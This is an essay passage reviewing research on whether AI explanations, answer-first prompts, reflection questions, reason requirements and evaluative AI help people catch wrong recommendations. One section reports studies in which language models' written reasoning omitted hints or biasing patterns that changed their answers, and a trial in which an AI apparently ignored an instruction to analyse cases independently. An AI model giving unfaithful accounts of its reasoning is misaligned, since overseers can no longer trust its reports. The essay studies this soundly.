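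Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found a more encouraging result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), they ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI system. They argued that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against its benefit. Participants' overreliance depended on the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake.

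A simple version of the calculation shows why. Let *p* be the probability that the recommendation is right, *L* the loss from accepting a wrong one and *k* the cost of a check that would reveal the error. Checking is worthwhile if

(1 − *p*)*L* > *k*.

If the system is right 80% of the time and accepting a wrong answer means a loss of *L*, checking an answer is worth at most 0.2*L*. Suppose that solving the maze oneself takes effort worth 0.5*L* and following a route the system has drawn takes effort worth 0.1*L*. A sensible person will then check the answer if the system has drawn a route and accept it unchecked otherwise. A larger reward raises *L* and makes more checks worthwhile.

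This would also explain why earlier explanations did so little. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading task in which people could check the AI's work by reading the passage or the AI's summary and explanation. Vasconcelos noted that the two methods were equally hard, so it was no surprise that people accepted the answer without checking.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, 2024) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. An account of how the system reasoned may be accurate and easy to follow without making the answer verifiable. Fok and Weld also think that most decisions can't be verified easily, whatever the explanation, which limits what better explanations can achieve.

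The maze meets their condition almost perfectly. Suppose the system recommends exit C and draws a route to it. A user who sees that the line reaches C without crossing a wall knows that C is right, however the system found it. If the line crosses a wall, the user knows that the route is bad, though C might still be reachable another way.

An explanation usually doesn't let a doctor verify a diagnosis. Suppose a system classifies a mole as melanoma and displays a heat map that highlights the mole's edge. The doctor can confirm that the edge is ragged, but harmless moles sometimes have ragged edges too, so she needs a biopsy to settle the matter. The heat map shows her where the system found its evidence, but not whether that evidence is good enough. Whether she can verify a diagnosis depends on the finding. If a heat map points to a hairline fracture that she has overlooked on an X-ray, she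 may then see the break for herself.

A study of skin disease published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 had nearly 800 participants, from lay people to primary care doctors. Lay people, who lacked the training to check the AI's diagnosis, were more likely to trust it when it came with a persuasive explanation, whether or not it was accurate, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* adds that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. Fok and Weld would want the opposite, because a vague explanation makes fewer claims that could turn out to be false. The doctors resisted wrong advice and did best with the AI's diagnosis alone. They were trained to examine the image themselves, and the explanation told them little more.

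SmarterArticles also describes experiments by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues (2026) that come close to a direct test, since they used similar kinds of support on two different tasks. In one task, people solved visual puzzles by choosing the shape that completes a pattern. In one experiment, 27 participants answered each puzzle three times. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after then reading or viewing an explanation. Their confidence barely changed after they saw the answer but rose after the explanation, even though the explanation did not improve their accuracy.

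The other task used questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Eighty people answered ten questions each, with an AI system that was right 60% of the time.

| What participants saw | Share of questions right |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% |
| Answer and probability | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 72.5% |

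Only the group with the language model's explanations beat the AI system. Where the AI was wrong, this group answered 47.5% of the questions correctly, against 35.0% in the probability group. The totals imply that it also got about 89% right where the AI was right, against 55%. So the explanations helped both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, which they did not do for the car buyers. This fits the verification argument, because a reader can test a claim about a flaw in an argument by rereading the argument, whereas with a visual puzzle she first has to translate the words back into shapes.

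One result in the table fits less well. The group that saw the experts' explanations did worse than the AI alone, even though those explanations concerned the same kind of question and readers could in principle have checked them just as easily. A checkable explanation may still omit the step that would have exposed the error, or take more effort to check than readers will give it. Each group also had only 20 people, and the two tasks differed in more than their explanations, so the contrast between puzzles and LSAT questions is suggestive at best.

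An explanation can also show a reviewer what information the system lacks, which helps even if she can't verify the answer. For example, if the explanation says that a patient "lives alone", a nurse who has met the patient's niece can tell that the system doesn't know about her. People may not appreciate this use. *Preference for Explainable AI*, by the economist Alex Chan (2026), reports a lending experiment in which participants undervalued explanations even when these complemented their own private information and made their decisions more accurate.

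### Written reasons for rejecting a proposal

The evidence so far concerns tasks with a right answer, or at least one that experts had fixed in advance. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied a mixture of factual questions and judgment calls in real work. Working with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for socially useful ventures, they had 72 experts and 156 community screeners assess 48 proposals entered in a 2024 competition on global health equity. At this first stage, a screener decided whether a proposal was good enough to advance.

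Some screeners assessed proposals without AI. Others saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail a proposal, with or without a written rationale. The criteria ranged from objective ones, which a screener could settle from facts in the application, to subjective ones, which called for an opinion. Screeners in either AI group were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than those without AI.

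Rationales made no significant difference on the objective criteria. On the subjective ones, screeners followed the recommendation 12 points more often when it came with a rationale, and the experts were no less susceptible than the others. Rationales therefore had the most influence exactly where screeners had the fewest means of checking them. Mouse-tracking data point the same way. When the AI recommended failing a proposal on objective grounds, screeners who clicked around more in its recommendation overrode it more often, especially if they had a rationale to examine. (They may have clicked more because they already had doubts.)

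The researchers judged the quality of the screeners' decisions by comparing them with those of four human experts. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that, in the 2026 version of the research, bare recommendations improved the decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. Screeners who read rationales were particularly likely to follow advice to reject, and they turned down substantially more proposals that the expert panel would have advanced. The researchers interpret this as screeners accepting "persuasive text" instead of checking for themselves.

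*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), an earlier conference paper by the same team, reports a milder result. Screeners with either kind of AI help did better than those without, and rationales added no further benefit. Both papers find that rationales increased compliance without improving quality. The later paper's finding that rationales wiped out the gain from the bare recommendation is less certain.

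The extra compliance that a rationale produces is also easy to exaggerate. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, screeners agreed with the AI in roughly 75% of cases with or without a rationale, while those who worked alone reached the AI's verdict 54% of the time. Most of the influence therefore came from the recommendation itself, and the rationale mattered mainly in certain kinds of cases.

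In this experiment, a decision was "wrong" if it differed from the panel's, though another panel might have decided differently on a subjective criterion. The direction of the errors still matters for anyone who screens proposals, because a later reviewer can stop a weak proposal that passes the first stage, but nobody reviews a good proposal again once it fails.

### When the stated reasons did not produce the answer

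Lane and colleagues warn readers against the natural assumption that a written rationale describes how the system reached its recommendation. A language model generates the recommendation and the rationale by the same process, predicting plausible text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the considerations in the rationale determined the recommendation.

Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes three easily confused qualities of explanations. An explanation is *plausible* if it makes sense to people, *useful* if it helps them achieve their aim, and *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the model's output. A fluent rationale can be plausible without being faithful, and it may then give users unwarranted confidence or hide how the model goes wrong. Sun compares highlighted passages, written explanations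 and step-by-step reasoning, and concludes that no single form or measure is enough for every task.

Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody has a list of a model's true reasons to compare with its explanation. Researchers therefore introduce an influence themselves and check whether the explanation mentions it, much as Nisbett and Wilson did with the stockings. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their written reasoning defended the choice without mentioning the pattern.

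In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested two models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models have since replaced both, so the rates may well be different now. The result shows that even a long, detailed chain of reasoning can leave out something that changed the answer. The rest of the reasoning may still have mattered, since the model may have compared several answers and used the hint only to choose between them.

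Measures of faithfulness also need testing, because a low score may mean either that the model's explanation is unfaithful or that the measure is poor. Part of Sun's thesis examines how reliable these measures are for step-by-step reasoning.

Now suppose that the discharge system recommends sending the woman home mainly because patients from her ward rarely come back. Its written rationale reads "no fever for 48 hours, oxygen normal". Dr Chan accepts because she wants to finish her round, and copies the rationale into the record. The record now holds a justification that describes neither the system's reasons nor hers, but to an auditor it looks as if they agreed on those two grounds. Such copying is probably common, since most of the analysts in a study by Herdağdelen and colleagues repeated the agent's arguments.

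### When a borrowed rationale is still a sound ground

An unfaithful rationale can still be a good argument. If a language model guesses the answer to an LSAT question and then writes a valid argument for it, the guess does not make the argument less valid. A reader who follows each step has her own reason to accept the answer. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) draws a related distinction between the technical problem of opening up an opaque system and the ethical problems of using one in medicine, and argues that doctors and developers can address the ethical problems without solving the technical one.

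A borrowed rationale is a sound basis for a decision only if its claims are true, the reviewer has confirmed them without relying on the system, and they support the decision strongly enough given everything else she knows. "No fever, oxygen normal" can meet the first two conditions and fail the third. Both claims are true even of the patient whose oxygen falls when she walks, so Dr Chan could have confirmed them in the chart and still sent home someone who should have stayed.

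Such a check provides little reassurance, as a calculation shows. It again starts from a record of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, and assumes that every claim in the rationale proves true for 98% of right recommendations and 70% of wrong ones, since a system can usually find true things to say in support of a wrong answer. If the doctor finds that all the claims are true, the odds rise to 26.6 to 1, and the probability that the recommendation is right rises from 95% to about 96%. She learns much more if she finds a false claim, because the odds then fall to about 1.3 to 1, or 56%.

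Faithfulness matters again when the doctor finds a false claim in the rationale. If the system relied on that claim, the error counts heavily against the recommendation. If the rationale was written after the fact and doesn't reflect what the system relied on, false claims may turn up about as often with right recommendations as with wrong ones, and finding one mainly shows her that the system writes careless rationales. She can use true claims as grounds wherever they come from, but she can treat a false claim as evidence against the recommendation only if the explanation is faithful.

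Users also need an explanation to find out whether the system is using a reason it should not use. In Alex Chan's lending experiment, participants acted as lenders and received an AI system's predictions of who would default. When explanations revealed that the system penalised borrowers for being non-White or female, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. A rationale that cited only the borrower's income might have been true, relevant and easy to check, but it would have hidden the discrimination from both the lender and the borrower.

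Some reviewers avoid explanations of AI recommendations, apparently because they don't want to learn about discrimination. In a lending experiment, when participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the AI's predictions but avoided the explanations. This avoidance weakened when the explanations were purely financial or left out the borrowers' demographics. A bank that makes explanations optional should therefore expect the loan officers with the strongest financial interest in the recommendation to skip them.

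## Asking the user for a reason

An explanation gives the doctor the system's reasons, but a hospital can also ask for hers. The discharge screen could prompt her for an answer before showing the recommendation, show her questions about the decision she is planning, or require her to write down why she made her decision.

### Answering before seeing the recommendation

*Cognitive forcing* adds a step to the interface that makes people think before or while they see a recommendation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where such steps include checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Recording an answer first should protect against anchoring, because a doctor who has already decided against discharging a patient today can compare that decision with the system's recommendation to discharge.

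Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran the best-known test, reported in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI system picked the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others faced one of three forcing steps: they answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it.

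| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps more than tripled the share of AI errors that participants corrected, though people without any AI still did far better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because participants also made less use of good advice. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the figures imply that when the AI was right, participants found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if its explanation appeared at once, and about 67% of the time with a forcing step. That five-point loss is too uncertain to rely on, but if the same rates held for a system that was right 95% of the time, the forcing steps would lower overall accuracy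 by nearly four points.

The three steps did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to think that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

Participants rated the systems with forcing steps as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted these systems slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them often, though both differences could be due to chance. A clearer result was that participants who trusted and liked a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A hospital that chose the interface its doctors preferred might therefore choose the one that lets the most errors through. In *Accepting AI's suggestions is harder when you think*, published in Communications of the ACM, the researcher Riva suggests that professionals in high-stakes work may put up with more friction than consumers.

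Buçinca and colleagues also worried that forcing steps mainly help people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called *need for cognition*. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, only people high in this trait improved significantly when the AI was wrong. But on finding the right ingredient, the others improved almost as much (from 9% to 26%) as those high in the trait (from 8% to 29%).

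*When are cognitive forcing functions interesting* (2022) urges some caution about such "small nudge, big effect" findings, and later results justify that caution. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing steps did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced.

### The heart-sound trial

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports a trial of whether answering first helps physicians notice that an AI system has started to fail. The 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They were told that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten,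 five of the next ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half listened, answered, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. The researchers expected this second group to do better, but in the last block, where the AI was always wrong, the second group got 52.1% of its final answers right, compared with 64.6% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. There were only two options, so these percentages are also the rates at which each group rejected wrong recommendations.

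Among the physicians who answered first, accuracy before seeing the AI's answer stayed about the same throughout, but final accuracy dropped below it once the AI became unreliable. In the last block, the AI contradicted every right answer, so physicians who had answered correctly became wrong if they switched to the AI's answer. Their confidence in their first answers also fell, although those answers were no worse, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% made physicians doubt themselves instead of the system. Only 12.5% of all participants mentioned the AI's decline unprompted, and only 37.5% reported it when asked directly about changes in the system.

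The trial does not establish that answering first is harmful. The gap in the last block was one and a quarter recordings out of ten, and with 24 people in each group, a simple comparison of the two averages gives a *p*-value of about 0.09. The groups' results did change differently over the four blocks (*p* = 0.037), but averaged over all 40 recordings there was almost no difference between them. The last block also combined an AI that was always wrong with mismatched pictures, so it is unclear which of them produced the gap. Real faults are often subtler than those in the last block and may come and go.

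A randomized experiment with trainee teachers, reported in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, had the opposite result. Participants chose a teaching plan and a rationale for it. Those who did so before seeing the AI's recommendation were less likely to reproduce misleading advice in both the plan and the rationale. Nearly all of the benefit came from cases where the AI was wrong.

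The difference may depend on whether people had a reason they could check when the AI contradicted them. The trainee teachers could compare their rationale with the written scenario, but a physician who thinks she has heard a faint murmur has only a yes or no answer and may be unable to describe what she heard. If this is right, a doctor should record a reason along with her first answer, such as "still breathless when she talks". No one has tested this explanation directly, and the physicians had also read that their system was 96% accurate, which alone might explain why they deferred to it.

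If a hospital collects the doctor's answer first, it should not show that answer to the AI system. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomized trial in which some clinicians gave their own assessment before an AI system offered a second opinion. The researchers had instructed the system to analyse the case independently before considering the clinician's view, but the transcripts suggested that it did not. A doctor who takes such a system's agreement as confirmation may be seeing her own opinion repeated.

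### Questions about a planned decision

A *reflection machine* is a second computer system that asks the reviewer questions about the decision she is planning but recommends nothing. *Reflection Machines* (Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2023) describes how one might work for decisions about treating chronic low back pain. Doctors at a Dutch clinic already use a tool that predicts how likely each patient is to benefit from surgery, from a combined physical and psychological programme, or from neither.

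In their example, a 40-year-old man has had back pain for over a year. It spreads to both legs when he walks, is worse downhill than uphill, and eases when he rests. The tool estimates his chance of benefiting from surgery at 28%, so the surgeon sends him to the combined programme, where his pain persists. A physiotherapist eventually wonders whether he has spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal. A scan confirms it, and three months after an operation he has no symptoms. The authors suggest that a reflection machine could have raised the physiotherapist's question at the start.

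To choose its questions, the machine would look for

- the weakest evidence for the planned decision;
- the strongest evidence for the alternative;
- missing evidence, such as a test nobody has done, that could have changed the recommendation considerably.

In the discharge case, the third item would single out the walk down the corridor. If her oxygen fell sharply during the walk, the probability that discharge is right would drop from 95% to about 32%, on the figures assumed earlier. Taking her temperature again would probably reveal almost nothing. So if the machine has good estimates of how often each finding occurs, "What happens to her oxygen when she walks?" is a far better question than "Are you sure about the fever?"

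The back-pain story is weaker evidence, because the authors chose it knowing the diagnosis. A machine that asked about stenosis whenever it was conceivable would also send many patients for unnecessary scans.

Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making*, set out ten types of question that such a machine could ask. They adapted a scheme for Socratic questioning in classrooms and combined it with a list of questions that users commonly ask about AI systems. Their templates include "How relevant is data x?" and "Does diagnosis Y follow from symptom x?". Applied to the discharge case, the ten types might produce these questions:

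| Type | Question for the ward doctor |
|---|---|
| Case information | Was she resting when the nurse measured her oxygen? |
| Relevance of data | How relevant is a normal temperature if she is taking paracetamol? |
| Dataset | Did the system learn from enough patients over 70? |
| Causal structure | Does it follow from two days without fever that she can cope at home? |
| Alternatives | Could she leave tomorrow, with a visiting nurse? |
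| The doctor's assumptions | Are you assuming that she still lives alone? |
| Stakeholder preferences | Does she want to go home today? |
| Consequences | Who will notice if she gets worse tonight? |
| Possible changes | What could you arrange that would make going home safer? |
| Model behaviour | Would a slightly lower oxygen level have changed the recommendation? |

Several of these questions would have helped Dr Chan, who never asked about the niece. The question about the system's dataset would be of little use to her, since a ward doctor cannot answer it during a round. Fischer and colleagues say that developers and regulators should test the system, and that the doctor's questions should not shift that job onto her.

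Most of this remains a proposal. An earlier prototype from Radboud University in the Netherlands covered two medical and two legal cases, each with four possible answers. It compared the user's answer with the facts of the case and turned a mismatch into a question. The researchers used partly simulated data to check whether the questions were specific and varied, but did not test them on users. Fischer and colleagues consulted an orthopaedic surgeon, an orthopaedic researcher and several education researchers, who considered the taxonomy relevant. The team has not yet tested whether the questions improve decisions, but cites an experiment by Danry and colleagues (2023) in which people judged the logic of a claim more accurately when an AI system phrased its explanation as a question.

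*Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) also tested a question-asking chatbot, but in a different setting, with 128 people who were facing a major life decision. Participants wrote down their thoughts and then answered at least ten questions from a chatbot. One version tracked how much each person had written about feelings and values, outside circumstances, and past experience, and asked about whatever they had neglected or barely developed. Compared with a chatbot that did no such tracking, it drew out language that mixed more kinds of thinking, and participants felt better supported. But a chatbot that asks about feelings will naturally get more words about feelings. The study also cannot show whether decisions improved, because nobody made a decision during it.

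Measuring reflection is also difficult. *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer and Schraffenberger, 2025) notes that brain recordings and pupil measurements take a lot of effort and expertise. It proposes a questionnaire, with items such as whether the system helped the user explore alternatives. That would be easier, but people are poor judges of how much an AI system influenced them, and they may also be poor judges of how much it made them think. A safer test would be to count how many wrong and right recommendations doctors reject, with and without the questions meant to prompt reflection.

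A reflection machine can also put extra pressure on the user. One method in the Radboud prototype compared the user's answer with the recommendation, so it could produce an objection only when the two differed. If a machine questions every decision, doctors may soon get into the habit of clicking the questions away.

### Having to answer to someone

Research on accountability suggests that when a doctor writes a justification for the record, its effect depends a great deal on who she thinks may read it. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed experiments in which people expected to explain their judgments to others. This expectation made people think more carefully and self-critically mainly when they learned of it before forming an opinion and did not know the audience's views. The audience also had to be well informed, interested in accuracy and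 in how people reached their judgments, and entitled to ask for an explanation.

People who know what their audience wants to hear tend to shift towards that view. If they learn only after making a decision that they will have to explain it, they tend to defend it. Extra thought can even make judgments worse, for example when people give weight to irrelevant details because they are trying to consider everything.

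Dr Dunn's note does not meet most of these conditions. She types it after making up her mind, and she may expect the only reader to be a manager who wants beds freed by noon. It would be better to tell her at the start of the shift that a senior doctor from another ward will pick two of the morning's decisions and ask how she reached them.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether accountability changes how people use an automated aid. Student volunteers carried out several flight-monitoring tasks at once, with an aid that sometimes missed a problem or gave a wrong instruction. Those who expected to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer of the problems that the aid missed and followed fewer of its wrong instructions.

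The same research programme had less success with professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that telling airline pilots they would be accountable made no difference. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. A hospital's doctors are already accountable to patients, colleagues and courts, so reminding them may also add little.

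In both experiments, participants expected to answer to a person. Neither experiment shows that filling in a text box has the same effect.

### When only rejections need a reason

Many systems let a user accept a recommendation with one click and ask for a reason only if she declines. This makes accepting easier than declining, though it seems sensible because rejections are rarer and the hospital wants to learn from them.

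Suppose a doctor thinks the recommendation has a probability *q* of being right. A wrong decision costs her *L*, whichever way she errs, and writing a reason for a rejection costs her *j* in time and trouble. Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*L*, and rejecting has an expected cost of *qL* + *j*. She will reject only if

*q* < 1/2 − *j*/(2*L*).

If the doctor doesn't have to write a reason for rejecting a recommendation, she rejects it whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If writing the reason is a fifth as bad for her as a wrong decision (*j* = 0.2*L*), her threshold for accepting falls from 50% to 40%. She will then accept a recommendation that she gives a 45% chance of being right, although she believes it is probably wrong. *L* may feel small to a tired doctor whose patients rarely come back to her, and the effect will then be larger.

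The clearest evidence that requiring a reason changes behaviour comes from prompts about antibiotics. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomized trial in 47 American practices. In some practices, clinicians who prescribed an antibiotic for an infection that antibiotics do not help had to type a justification, which then appeared in the patient's record. If they left the box empty, the record showed "no justification given". Clinicians did not have to give a reason for not prescribing. Over 18 months, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% in practices with the prompt and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control practices, so the prompt accounted for a drop of about seven percentage points.

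Requiring a reason for only one of the choices was a good idea in that trial, because the researchers knew which choice was usually wrong. Users review AI recommendations to find out which ones are wrong. Requiring a reason only for rejections discourages users from rejecting wrong recommendations as well as right ones.

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a score for each defendant's risk of missing court or committing a new offence. Release without money bail became the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, and judges who departed from it had to give a reason. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found that such releases rose sharply when the law took effect, but that the change eroded as judges returned to their old habits.

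In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright found that the judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. Having to give a reason evidently did not stop them from treating similar people differently. In later work on Kentucky, Albright found that a lenient recommendation made judges more lenient, separately from the effect of the score. One explanation is that the recommendation protects judges from blame if someone they release commits a crime. Because the law changed the score, the default and the duty to give reasons together, Kentucky's experience cannot show how much the duty contributed. It does show that a default with a reason requirement can change decisions quickly without the change lasting.

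Requiring a reason for every decision removes the imbalance only if accepting and rejecting take equal effort to justify, which they usually don't. A doctor who accepts the AI's recommendation can copy "no fever, oxygen normal" from the screen, but one who rejects it must find something the screen does not show. An even-handed form would have to ask both doctors for something they can't copy.

### Boilerplate and spoiled judgment

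Busy people often write as little as a form allows. Grizzle, Mahmood and colleagues examined 291,890 overrides of drug interaction alerts at six medical centres for American veterans (*Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, 2007). Prescribers had to enter a reason to override a critical alert, yet 53% of the entries contained no actual reason. Only 20% of the entries for critical alerts were useful to the pharmacists who checked the prescriptions.

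If a text box accepts any entry, giving a reason takes almost no effort, so the box neither discourages overrides nor produces information. If the hospital rejects poor entries, the information may improve, but giving a reason takes more effort. When only overrides require a reason, that effort pushes prescribers further towards accepting the recommendation. Alerts that are usually irrelevant make matters worse, because a prescriber who has typed the same true reason fifty times has little cause to write a new one.

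Trying sincerely to give reasons can also make people's judgements worse. Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, asked students to taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had ranked from very good to very poor. Students who simply rated the jams agreed moderately well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55. Those who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam hardly agreed with the experts (0.11). In a second experiment, students who analysed their reasons for choosing college courses were less likely to choose the ones that earlier students had rated highly.

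Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people adjust their judgment to fit the reasons that are easiest to put into words. A student who can describe a jam's lumps but not its flavour may start to judge the jam by its lumps.

The experts' ranking is a debatable standard for how much a student should enjoy a jam, and students have little practice describing jam. Doctors have a large vocabulary for illness and are trained to use it, so writing down their reasons may do them less harm. The risk is greatest when people can recognise something they can't yet explain, like the neonatal nurses who recognised infections before they could name the cues. If such a nurse has to choose a reason from a list, she may pick "temperature normal" and talk herself out of a correct suspicion. The form should therefore let her record that her judgement is based on an impression.

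### A record form for the discharge decision

A hospital could replace the single line of text in its log with four fields, the same for acceptance and rejection. (A later section covers what the law requires it to record.) At the start of the shift, the doctor reads that a colleague from another ward will discuss two of the day's decisions with him, chosen at random. Dr Abel's entries might look like this:

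| Field | When he accepts | When he rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before the recommendation appears: should she leave today, stay, or are you unsure? Why? | Leave. She looks well and is eating. | Unsure. She is breathless when she talks. |
| 2. What did you check that is not on this screen? You may answer "nothing". | Walked her down the corridor, oxygen steady. Niece has moved in. | Walked her down the corridor, oxygen fell to 85%. |
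| 3. What decided it: a finding, an impression, the system's record, or something other than the patient? | A finding | A finding |
| 4. What would have changed your decision? | A sharp fall in oxygen on walking | Steady oxygen on walking |

Lerner and Tetlock's review and the experiment by Skitka and colleagues give the advance notice some of the best support, but the pilots' results suggest that it may do little for professionals.

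The evidence for the first field is mixed. Answering first was one of the steps that helped in the meal experiment, and it protected the trainee teachers, but it did not help with the heart sounds. Regardless of those results, the field also gives the hospital the initial answer it needs to measure reliance. Schlicker and colleagues add that assessing cases independently may help physicians keep their diagnostic skills, but that it takes time.

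No experiment has tested the second field. The case for it is that Dr Chan cannot fill it in by copying the screen, whether she accepts or rejects the recommendation. She could make something up, but inventing a visit to the patient is far more serious than repeating "oxygen normal", and the colleague who discusses the case can ask the patient whether it happened. If Dr Bell writes "nothing" thirty times in a morning, the hospital at least learns that nobody is checking.

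The third field is also untested, and it depends on users being honest. It is meant to let Dr Bell record his unease without inventing a reason, and to let Dr Dunn mention the bed. She will probably do so only if the hospital treats her entry as information about its shortage of beds and does not punish her for it.

The fourth field has indirect support. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston found that people judged evidence on a disputed question more fairly after asking themselves how they would have viewed it if it had pointed the other way. Telling people to be fair and unbiased did not help. The field also gives the hospital a stated condition it can later test with an invented case. However, nobody has shown that the field makes doctors better at rejecting wrong AI recommendations.

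At a minute per patient, thirty forms would take half an hour of the doctor's morning. The hospital could require the full form for only a few randomly chosen patients, as long as it selects them before the doctor decides. It could then compare his decisions with and without the form, and drop any field that doesn't help catch errors.

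## Giving evidence and alternatives instead of one recommendation

Asking a doctor for reasons achieves little if the screen doesn't show her the information she needs to form them. A system that shows only one option and the case for it leaves her to work out the alternatives and what would count against the recommendation. Several researchers have therefore proposed designs that either drop the recommendation or keep it and add a comparison or a test.

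### Evaluative AI

*Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes two imaginary friends who give advice. Bluster always tells you the right answer and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are planning, tells you what speaks for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you mention, but never gives an answer. Most AI decision support works like Bluster. Miller proposes *evaluative AI*, which works more like Prudence. The user names hypotheses, such as possible diagnoses, and the system gives evidence for and against each without picking one.

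In Miller's example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could belong to any of seven categories. The system highlights three as likely. When the doctor opens one of them, basal cell carcinoma, she sees the evidence for it (the lesion's position on the back, its colour, the scarring and the occasional bleeding) and against it (its asymmetric shape, the itching and a recent change of colour). She can then open melanoma and compare the two.

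Miller derives six criteria for good decision support from research on how people decide, and uses them to judge both single recommendations and evaluative AI.

| Criterion | The system helps the user to | Single recommendation | Evaluative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | find options and narrow them down | No | Yes |
| Possibilities | see what could happen under each option | For one option | Yes |
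| Judgement | judge which outcomes are likely | For one option | Yes |
| Value | see how the outcomes would affect the people concerned | No | No |
| Trade-offs | weigh the options against each other | No | Yes |
| Understanding | see how the system works and when it fails | No | Yes |

Explaining a recommendation lets users understand it, but most of the other gaps remain. A doctor who disagrees with "discharge today" learns why the system prefers it, but not whether tomorrow would be a good choice. Evaluative AI fails on value too, which matters for recommendations like the nursing home, where the woman's own priorities should largely determine the decision.

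Miller also worries that a recommendation makes people fixate on one hypothesis. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This suggests that starting from one option may do little harm if something prompts the doctor to try to refute it.

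### Three tests of evaluative AI

The first controlled test had a good result. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Their system calculated a *weight of evidence* for each feature of a house:

weight = log [*P*(feature | hypothesis) / *P*(feature | any other hypothesis)].

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. If living alone were twice as common among patients who should stay in hospital as among those who can leave, its weight for the hypothesis that a patient can leave would be log ½, or about −0.69.

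One group saw the system's answer with the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence but not the answer. The third saw the evidence for and against all three price ranges, also without the answer. The researchers chose the twelve houses so that the system was wrong about half of them.

| | Answer and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the system when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
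| Disagreed with it when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Average time for the task | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

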